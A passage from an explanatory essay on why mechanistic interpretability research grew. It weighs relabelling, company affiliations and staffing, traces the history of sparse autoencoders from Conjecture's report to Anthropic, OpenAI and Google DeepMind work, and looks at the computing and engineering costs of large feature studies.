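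All three counts show rapid growth, but the broad one grew much more slowly than the two that depend on a single phrase. The counts cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap. The two narrow counts also started from lower numbers, a problem Erdil and colleagues warned about, and this may explain some of it too. Researchers may also have increasingly used the phrase for work they would have done anyway.

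### Old work under a new label

Suppose 270 papers a year studied the internals of AI models in both 2024 and 2025. If 10% of them used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024 and 37% used it in 2025, a keyword search would find 27 papers from 2024 and 100 from 2025. The count would be 3.7 times as high in the second year, even though the number of papers on the subject had stayed the same.

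These figures are invented, but language researchers did adopt the label for work they were already doing, and it also came to cover more methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers have adopted some of the saliency methods that Olah coined the term to exclude. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that people now often class probing as mechanistic too, although it is older than the term. They also link the growth in publications since 2020 to the term's introduction.

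Like relabelling, moving work from forums to conferences, as the newer community did, raises the count of papers even if the amount of research stays the same. Someone who posted three studies online in 2022 and submitted three similar ones to conferences in 2025 would appear to have gone from no papers to three.

A fair test would have reviewers classify a random sample of papers from each year by what the researchers did, without seeing whether the papers used the phrase. The closest attempt so far is a 2026 project in which an AI model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and assigned 657 of those to interpretability, coincidentally the same number as in the preprint count for 2025. Interpretability was the largest safety topic overall, and it overtook work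 on defending models against hostile inputs in 2023.

Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword search found only 140 papers from 2023 to 2025. The AI classification covers more years but fewer conferences, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that many interpretability papers don't use the label, so the keyword count could still grow a lot through relabelling.

Safety research as a whole also grew under this method, from 370 papers in 2024 to 744 in 2025. These papers didn't need any particular keyword to count, so relabelling is a less likely explanation, although authors can still change how they describe their work in an abstract. Mechanistic interpretability probably grew a great deal in 2025, but the 3.7 figure may well overstate how much.

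### Company names on papers

The 2026 project also checked who wrote the safety papers. It covers every safety topic rather than interpretability alone, but it is the largest available count by affiliation:

| Organisation | Papers with at least one author | Papers it led |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 42 |
| OpenAI | 74 | not among the top three |
| Anthropic | 51 | not among the top three |

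At most 232 papers, or 10% of the total, have an author from one of the three companies. The number is lower if any paper had authors from two of them. When the project credited each paper only to the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the project applied looser rules to non-corporate organisations than to companies.

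The better of the two methods depends on the question. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that academics were usually the first authors when companies and universities wrote papers together. If every paper with a company author counts as company research, companies therefore get credit for a lot of work that academics led. Counting only the leading organisation leaves out the company's contribution to those papers, which might be advice, computing power or access to a model.

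Papers with a company author aren't unusual in AI research either. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) sampled 100 papers at random from EMNLP 2022, a large conference on language processing, and found that 44 had an industry affiliation. A paper counted if it had at least one industry author, though requiring a majority gave similar results. The 44% covers every company, so 10% for just three companies isn't necessarily low, but that share doesn't suggest that the three dominate the writing of safety papers.

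The strongest evidence against the company explanation is that only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders that the project tracked. The share with such a link fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The tracked organisations' output grew over that period, but the rest of the research community's grew much faster.

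This is also evidence against the argument that charities drove the growth, since the search included grant acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy appeared on 120 papers, more than any of the three companies, but that is only about 5% of the total. The pattern fits better with ordinary researchers responding to powerful models, or picking up methods that others had published.

These percentages are only a rough guide to interpretability. The project probably missed about a tenth of affiliations. More importantly, Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability work on its own website, so a count of conference papers omits much of the largest company team's work.

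Delaney and colleagues avoided that problem by including papers on company websites, along with preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies. They counted 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability, or about seven a year from the three companies combined. Even if that count left out many posts that the companies didn't present as papers, their share of the field's output would be modest. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which includes blog posts, lists 21 safety outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Those 48 outputs cover all safety topics and are a selection rather than a full count.

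The companies look much more important in counts of staff than in counts of papers, partly because students and academics write many papers without appearing on lists of full-time safety staff, and partly because company teams put more people and engineering into each paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and a student's first conference paper each count as one, so paper counts are a better measure of how many people take part than of influence, which would need evidence from citations.

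### One attempt to divide up the growth

Economists often divide growth into the part that extra inputs explain and the remainder. The same method works here, using Anthropic's team as a rough stand-in for company investment. Anthropic had 18 interpretability staff in June 2024 and 40 on the September 2025 list. The second figure is probably a maximum because it may include other safety staff. The team therefore probably grew by a factor of at most 2.2 in 15 months, or about 1.9 a year.

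Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7 times from 2024 to 2025. Dividing 3.7 by 1.9 leaves a factor of about 1.95, so the number of papers grew nearly twice as much as the team did. The expansion of the conferences accounts for a factor of 1.4, which leaves another 1.4 to explain:

3.7 ≈ 1.9 (Anthropic's staff) × 1.4 (larger conferences) × 1.4 (everything else)

At least four things could fill the remaining gap:

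- **Outside entrants.** New researchers at universities and start-ups would add papers without adding to Anthropic's staff. But the full-time staff outside Anthropic also grew about 1.9 times a year, from 33 in April 2024 to 82 in September 2025. Those employees don't close the gap by themselves, so any extra entrants would have to be mostly students and academics missing from the list.
- **Accumulated knowledge.** Libraries such as TransformerLens and ready-made sparse autoencoders such as Gemma Scope could let the same number of people finish more papers.
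- **Computing power.** Cheaper or more plentiful computing would let each researcher run more experiments. None of these counts measures it.
- **Relabelling.** Some of the extra papers may be work that researchers would previously have described in other terms.

This calculation illustrates the method but doesn't prove what caused the growth. Anthropic's staff didn't write most of the hundred papers, and a common cause could have increased both the number of staff and the number of papers. The result also depends on the estimate of the team's size. With 30 people instead of 40, the team would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the unexplained factor would rise from 1.4 to 1.8.

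The calculation also assumes that doubling staff doubles output. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, as they do in the research equation when λ is 0.5, staff growth of 1.9 times would produce only about 1.4 times as many papers. The unexplained part would then be as large as the staff contribution and the conference growth combined. Someone who favours the company explanation could argue instead that each new employee at Anthropic inspired several papers elsewhere, and the totals are compatible with either adjustment.

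Headcount has become a poorer measure of effort in 2026, because AI agents now do part of the research. Nick Cammarata, for example, used AI tools to help interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL when he returned to them that year. Twenty people with good agents might run more experiments than forty people ran without them, yet by headcount they would be counted as half the effort. An estimate of effort for 2026 would need to include the agents' work, perhaps measured by the computing power they use, but none of the three companies appears to publish that figure for its interpretability team.

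## Who first used sparse autoencoders on language models

The history of a single method can show whose ideas other people used, which counts of papers can't. This section follows sparse autoencoders because so many groups adopted them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge appear to have been the first to train one on a language model's activations, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They worked at Conjecture, an AI start-up, and their results on the language model were inconclusive. Two groups, one at Anthropic and one elsewhere, had clear successes within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

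### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes a model's activations, x, and calculates a strength for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

- f is the list of feature strengths, usually much longer than x.
- Each row of W_e is a direction that the encoder looks for in the activations, and b_e raises or lowers the total for each feature.
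- ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so a feature is either absent or present at some positive strength.
- Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the activations, and b_d is a constant starting point.
- x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of x.

Researchers feed in millions or billions of activations and adjust W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d to make the following loss as small as possible:

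loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalized. If λ is too high, hardly any features are active and the reconstruction is poor. If it is too low, the reconstruction can be excellent but the features meaningless. Researchers also keep each column of W_d at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long columns.

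Suppose a model stores three features (dogs, law and music) in a layer of two neurons. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The numbers are how far each neuron's activation is above or below its average. Neither neuron stands for a single subject, because the first rises for dogs and falls for law and music, while the second rises for law and falls for music.

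*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a 2023 guide to the Conjecture report, points out that ordinary linear algebra can't recover the strengths of features when there are more features than dimensions, such as three strengths from two numbers. Recovering them becomes possible if only a few features are present at once and their strengths are never negative.

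In this example the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. The activations (−0.5, 0.87) could mean law at strength 1 and nothing else, or dogs at 1, law at 2 and music at 1. Both answers rebuild the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so law alone gets the lower penalty.

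An encoder whose rows point in the three feature directions, with b_e and b_d set to zero, finds that answer in one step:

| Features present at strength 1 | Neurons | Encoder totals for dogs, law, music | Strengths after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Law | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Music | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dogs and law | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
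| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder is exactly right when one feature is present. With two, it identifies the right features but gives them half their true strength. With all three, the features cancel out and it detects nothing. As with superposition, larger layers can handle more features at once, but most features still have to be absent most of the time.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. A reader of the Conjecture report illustrated this with a single feature whose true strength is 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the estimated strength a, or (a − 2)² + a, it is lowest when a is 1.5. More generally, a penalty weight of λ makes the estimate for a lone feature λ/2 too low. Several later designs try to fix this.

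### From photographs to BERT

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, or dictionary learning, which describes data as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to photographs of natural scenes, and the items it learned resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Signal processing researchers developed the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from too few measurements, and Amodei describes sparse autoencoders as an existing technique from signal processing.

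Language researchers then tried sparse coding on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Faruqui and colleagues did so in 2015, and Arora and colleagues circulated their work on word meanings in 2016 and published it in 2018. In one example of such a result, the embedding of "apple" is a mixture of 0.22 "mobile and IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 other things. In 2018, four years before Conjecture, Subramanian and colleagues used an actual sparse autoencoder, though on word embeddings rather than the activations of a language model.

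*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Its four authors, including Olshausen, worked at Facebook AI Research, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University. Olshausen and Yubei Chen had co-written a 2019 paper that applied dictionary learning to word embeddings.

They studied BERT, which has 12 layers, and learned one set of features for all of them. They used an optimisation algorithm, rather than a trained encoder, to find the best feature strengths for each activation. One feature came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". In the earliest layer it responded equally to every use of the word, but by layer 4 it separated the verb from the other uses almost completely. A simple classifier that used only this feature's strength scored 96.5% at identifying the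 verb, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for the task. The result is impressive because nobody had trained the feature to recognise verbs, but the test covered only one word.

One of the more surprising features responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of the 200 words that activated it most strongly in layer 6 fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another responded to repeated passages, whatever the words were.

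Yun and colleagues wanted an alternative to probes because probes find only what researchers already expect. Olah gave charitable funders much the same reason later that year. People at another large technology company and two universities had identified the problem and found something close to the solution while Anthropic was still a new company.

One reason to doubt that Yun and colleagues were first is that Anthropic later described their BERT features as "undercomplete", meaning that there were fewer features than dimensions. If so, the method couldn't have undone superposition. But Yun and colleagues wrote that such features typically outnumber the dimensions, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

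### Conjecture's interim report

The Conjecture report appeared in December 2022, three months after Anthropic's paper on superposition in tiny networks. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that Anthropic's results had led them to look for a way to identify the hidden features. They tried the simplest method they could and tested it on artificial activations.

They made these activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features a sparse autoencoder should find. There were twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. The autoencoder recovered the true directions, although they had thought it might rebuild the activations well from the wrong features. It worked for penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3, and with up to eight times as many learned features as true ones, so researchers wouldn't need to know in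 advance how many features a model had.

Next they trained autoencoders on a small six-layer language model. They had no list of its true features, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same features. Large enough autoencoders had done so on the artificial data, but on the language model they often learned quite different features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of these matched the features the model used.

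The same three authors repeated the comparison on an even smaller model in *Minor sparse coding update*, which covers work from January and February 2023. This time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected they hadn't trained the original autoencoders for long enough. He also regretted dividing the penalty by the number of learned features, which made good settings harder to find. Logan Smith, an outside researcher, seems to have spotted that mistake during the follow-up project.

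Conjecture published these rough results quickly so that other people could build on them, but it kept its code private. Because the code was private, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data in June 2023 and shared new code. It also mentioned that Trenton Bricken had replicated the experiment at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before its publication.

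### Two papers in autumn 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues got the method to work on real language models. The five authors were affiliated with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo, supervised the project. The paper cites the Conjecture report as its motivation and describes its approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues.

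They mainly studied two of EleutherAI's open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and worked on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics processor. To check whether the features made sense, they used a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it.
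2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word in other passages.
3. The feature's score is the correlation between these predictions and its real strengths.

On average, the features scored higher than random directions, the residual stream's own dimensions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last. Scores varied widely between features. Among the first five in one layer, a feature for the number 5 scored 0.57, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

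*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders got broadly similar scores on common quality measures whether the transformer was trained or had random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature is part of what the model learned in training.

The causal experiment by Cunningham and colleagues is better evidence. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should predict "Bob" as the next word. They then copied in feature strengths from the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob. This brought the model's predictions close to those for the Vanessa sentence, and they had to change fewer features than they did with one of the standard decompositions.

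The autoencoders still lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly like going from choosing the next word among 25 equally likely options to choosing among 40.

A few weeks later, on 4 October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which had 24 authors. It studied a smaller network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, but used 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as the 5 to 50 million in the other project's training runs.

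The Anthropic team hadn't started out committed to sparse autoencoders. Its 2022 paper had listed dictionary learning as one of three possible approaches, and the team also tried to train models with no superposition at all. That failed for a reason that Bricken and colleagues explain with a single neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word:

- If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model always gets that word right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
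- If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always has to guess between two words. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even though the network isn't storing extra features by superposition. The team concluded that changing the model wouldn't be enough and focused on decomposing its activations.

It also tried more sophisticated dictionary-learning methods, but chose sparse autoencoders because they could handle very large amounts of data and were about as powerful as the model's own layers. A stronger method might find information in the activations that the model itself couldn't use.

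The paper described its features in much more detail than earlier work had. When the autoencoder learned 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. When it learned 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded readable text. Similar features appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match there was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that the features weren't accidents of one training run.

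Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe the work by Cunningham's group as a parallel investigation. They credit the Conjecture authors with focusing on dictionary learning, especially sparse autoencoders, when Anthropic was treating this as one approach among several. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a member of Cunningham's group, says that both teams followed Conjecture's lead, although its author didn't know how directly Conjecture's report had inspired Anthropic. It adds that each team was pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

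### Improvements passed between groups

Anthropic showed its early results to several outside researchers and published their comments with the paper. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiment on an open one-layer model and released two trained autoencoders with a tutorial. He also questioned the decision by Cunningham's group to use the same directions in the encoder and the decoder, as in the example with dogs, law and music. His own autoencoders could learn the two separately, and the median similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. He concluded that researchers shouldn't force them to match, because detecting a feature and rebuilding it are different jobs.

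Google DeepMind's 2024 designs took this further. A gated autoencoder detects whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the detection, so it no longer shrinks the strength estimates.

JumpReLU solves the same problem with a threshold. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, an ordinary encoder can remove the unwanted 0.31s by subtracting 0.4 from every total, but this also reduces a true strength of 1 to 0.6. JumpReLU sets any total below 0.4 to zero and leaves the others, including the 1, unchanged.

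OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 used a simpler rule called top-k. It keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty λ‖f‖₁. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed this kind of autoencoder about ten years earlier, and OpenAI applied it at a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues had mentioned it in their review of related work.

Researchers outside OpenAI adopted top-k within months. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite an announcement by Nora Belrose that EleutherAI was releasing top-k autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. EleutherAI was also building software to explain the features automatically, and planned to move on to the 70-billion-parameter version. In December 2024 Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda modified OpenAI's rule to create BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs,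 so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

The same names recur across supposedly separate groups:

- Leo Gao gave feedback on a draft of Cunningham's paper, and was later the first author of OpenAI's GPT-4 paper.
- Arthur Conmy advised Cunningham's group on experiments, and then co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on gated autoencoders.
- Noa Nabeshima commented on the Conjecture report in 2022. In 2025 he and Nanda were among the authors of a design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and specific features together.

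By 2026, a researcher starting a paper on sparse autoencoders would draw on work from all of these groups. For example, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites the Conjecture report, Cunningham's paper, the gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, and work from EleutherAI on a rival method called transcoders. Company staff produced several of the improvements, but outsiders had helped to establish the method and later improved the companies' versions.

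### Would the idea have come anyway?

When two groups reach the same result within weeks, neither seems essential. If three groups each have an independent 50% chance of making a method work in a given year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). With two groups, it is still 75%. By this reasoning, the field would have had working sparse autoencoders in 2023 even if Anthropic had never tried them.

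That conclusion is well supported, because Cunningham's paper came out before Anthropic's and didn't depend on it. But the argument doesn't show that the field could have done without Anthropic, because the groups weren't independent. An earlier Anthropic paper, from 2022, had explained why single neurons were confusing and suggested dictionary learning as a remedy. The Conjecture authors responded to that paper, Cunningham's group responded to them, and Bricken knew about Conjecture's work from the start. Without the 2022 paper, all three projects could have been delayed.

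Cunningham's group also relied on OpenAI, which had developed the scoring procedure the group used, gave the group free use of its models to run it, and let staff discuss the experiments with them. Charities paid for much of the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one author and Open Philanthropy another, while MATS helped a third. Amodei's statement that Anthropic made the discovery "in parallel with others" is fair, but the researchers read each other's work and advised each other.

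The BERT paper drew on neuroscience and word embeddings, which suggests that some version of the idea would have arrived even without Anthropic's 2022 paper. It is unclear how much later the rest would have followed. Sharkey estimated that the Conjecture report had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, a modest estimate of his own influence. It implies that he expected someone else would have tried sparse autoencoders fairly soon.

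Defenders of the company explanation can reply that having an idea is different from getting a field to adopt it. They can point to the BERT paper, which had a famous co-author, Yann LeCun, and a website where readers could explore the features. Yet two and a half years later, Cunningham and colleagues still wrote that only "a limited number of previous works" had learned such features from trained models. Subramanian's autoencoder had been available even longer. If good ideas spread by themselves, language researchers would have been using this one widely by 2021.

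Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the later wave of work to Anthropic's paper. The timing can't confirm this, since Cunningham's paper appeared only weeks earlier and could have started a wave by itself. Anthropic also had advantages besides publicity. Its paper came with feature browsers for 90 sets of learned features and an appendix of practical advice, and Nanda's tutorial let newcomers examine a trained autoencoder straight away. Conjecture had released no code. Some of Anthropic's influence probably came from making the method easy to use, which a less famous company could also do with enough staff time.

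Still, Anthropic's name seems to have affected who got the credit. When one reader reviewed the Conjecture report on the forum where it had appeared, Sharkey pointed out that neither it nor Cunningham's paper could reasonably be called a reproduction of Anthropic's results, because both were published earlier. The reader apologised for confusing the order and was "more impressed with this paper" as a result.

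## What required a company's computing power and models

In 2023, Cunningham's group trained a sparse autoencoder on one graphics processor, without needing a company's resources. The case for company investment is stronger for later studies, which applied the method to much larger models and learned millions of features. Outsiders attempting similar work might lack money for computing, engineers to run the experiments, or access to the models. Grants can pay for the computing and some of the engineering, but they can't provide access to GPT-4's weights.

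### Five large studies

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) described autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The team called a feature dead if it stayed off through a sample of 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By that test, 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead, compared with 65% in the largest. That left about 12 million working features in the largest, well short of the 30 million that Amodei later cited.

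A month later, OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had learned 16 million features from one layer of GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. To reduce the number of dead features, they started each feature's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and added a second error term that trained dead features to help reconstruct what the live ones missed. This left about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic had got from a set twice the size.

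Even so, the features captured only part of what GPT-4 was doing. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the layer's real activations. The reconstructions scored 98.2% on one common measure, but that measure compares them with removing the layer's activations altogether, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred a stricter measure, by which the altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

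Lists of features don't show how the features work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a method for connecting them, which Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method relies on transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its features can replace the neurons. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature can also add to the output of every later layer.

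One of their examples explains how a model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, when the text ends with "(N". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate a feature for writing that word's first letter in the right position. Those features activate another for writing "DAG", which the model then writes. Even for a short prompt, the full graph of these connections can have millions of links, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and loses a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained.

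Google DeepMind built its two large projects for other people to use. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion one. The release had over 2,000, counting versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. The project took over 20% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also said that it took about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, and that the stored activations took up about as much space as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

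*Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes. Google DeepMind (2025) called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added cross-layer transcoders so that outsiders could trace circuits. These transcoders need a lot of computing because each layer's features connect to every later layer, so a model with twice as many layers needs about four times as much. The team reduced that to about twice as much by adapting Leo Gao's code for efficiently handling features that are mostly inactive. It still released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

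| Study | Model | Open weights | Features | Data or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | No | 34 million | Model size withheld |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | No | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Yes | Over 30 million in total | 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder; about 22 petabytes stored |
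| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers | No | Up to 30 million | About 16 billion tokens |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Yes | Up to 1 million per autoencoder | About 110 petabytes stored |

### Money for computing

Large feature sets get expensive quickly. Templeton and colleagues note that the computing an autoencoder needs grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training. Gao and colleagues found that a GPT-4 autoencoder with n features needed an amount of data proportional to about n^0.65 before it stopped improving. Combining the two gives:

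computing ∝ n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Ten times as many features would therefore take about 45 times as much computing. By this rule, going from 16 million features to the billion that Amodei suspects exist would take about 900 times as much, although Gao and colleagues warn that the trend must eventually break because the data per feature keeps shrinking. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet, where finding a full set of features would take far more computing than training the model had. Even the companies, which could afford more computing than anyone else, could not afford enough to find every feature.

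Small parts of the job needed much less computing power. Google DeepMind's engineers could train a 131,000-feature autoencoder on a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, using eight of Google's older AI chips. Training it on all 8 billion activations would take about 2 million batches, or roughly 24 hours. A university group could plausibly pay for that. Training 2,000 autoencoders at that speed on the same chips would take about five and a half years, though the actual autoencoders varied a lot in size.

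Lieberum and colleagues say that the computing power needed for a comprehensive set limits research outside industry, and these figures support this. But the researchers also point out that probes and steering vectors need little computing power. Outsiders could still do other kinds of interpretability research, even though the method that the companies had chosen to concentrate on needed a lot of computing power.

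Circuit tracing is cheaper than it sounds, at least on small open models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder on two versions of Gemma 2:

| Model | Features | Tokens | Hours on one Nvidia H100 chip | Cost at an assumed $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | $11,500 |

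The larger run would cost less than two weeks' pay for the interpretability manager Anthropic advertised for. These estimates leave out failed runs and storage, and the feature sets are much smaller than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues think people with less to spend could still learn something useful by using a separate transcoder for each layer, or even the model's ordinary neurons.

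Google DeepMind further reduced the computing power other researchers needed by training feature sets itself and releasing them for free. The download page for one of them, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, has a few lines of code for loading it with SAELens, a free library, and points users to notebook services that run in a web browser. EleutherAI had also released autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, so other researchers didn't have to train their own.

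It is harder to tell how much outsiders have discovered with these sets. McDougall and colleagues were encouraged by the quality of the research that the first Gemma Scope made possible, but they were judging their own team's product. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) appeared five months after the second release and describes that release as background for studying how further training changes a model. This suggests that researchers took it up quickly, though a description in a background section is weaker evidence than a discovery.

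### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Some of Anthropic's work, such as shuffling training data, needed engineers more than new ideas. An autoencoder trained on activations in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order, so researchers shuffle them first. Shuffling was trivial while the data fitted on one processor. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had to shuffle 100 billion data points of 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

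Its first solution split the shuffle into jobs that each read the whole dataset and wrote out one share of the result. With 100 jobs, the computers would have to read 100 terabytes 100 times, which is 10 petabytes. The team replaced this with a method that works in passes:

1. Each job reads a different part of the dataset, shuffles as much as it can hold in memory (100 gigabytes in Anthropic's example), and deals it into 100 files of 1 gigabyte.
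2. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. One enormous shuffle has become 100 shuffles, each a hundred times smaller.
3. If the smaller shuffles fit in memory, the jobs do them and finish. Otherwise they make another pass.

Each additional pass multiplies the amount of data that can be shuffled by 100, from 100 gigabytes with one pass to 100 petabytes with four. Two passes can handle only 10 terabytes, so Anthropic needed three for its 100 terabytes. The first pass split the data into pieces of 1 terabyte, the second split those into pieces of 10 gigabytes, and the third shuffled each piece in memory. The computers read the data three times instead of 100.

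Anthropic says none of this was new computer science. The team found the basic method in a public blog post and extended it. But they still had to build it and keep it running on many machines, and then start on the next problem, which was finding examples of text that activated each of several million features strongly or weakly in a dataset of 100 million tokens. The examples for any one feature were scattered across the dataset, so computers kept reading data they didn't need. The engineers added a step that sorted the relevant activations into separate files for each group of features.

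A small academic group would struggle to staff this work. Universities award doctorates for new findings, and a student who spent six months on a shuffle would have little to publish. An experienced engineer could do it faster but would expect a salary closer to what AI companies pay. Anthropic already employed people who had solved similar problems while training Claude, and it says their experience carried over. *Circuit Tracing* lists 27 authors and thanks the teams that trained the models and supported the computing cluster. A university lab would have had to find that help elsewhere.

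However, outsiders may not have needed such a thorough shuffle, so an academic group could probably have avoided Anthropic's worst problem. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only in groups of about a million. Their storage figures for Gemma 2 9B imply that each group took up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one good computer. They suspected a perfect shuffle wouldn't have helped much, but didn't check this systematically. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made results significantly worse, but they too suspected a partial one might do just as well.

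Published code has also reduced the need for engineers. Gao and colleagues released theirs, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library two months after the circuit tracing paper. The library works on popular open-weight models, and researchers can explore the graphs it produces on the website Neuronpedia. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, which had two staff according to the September 2025 list of safety organisations. A very small outside group could therefore help build important tools once a company had worked out the method.

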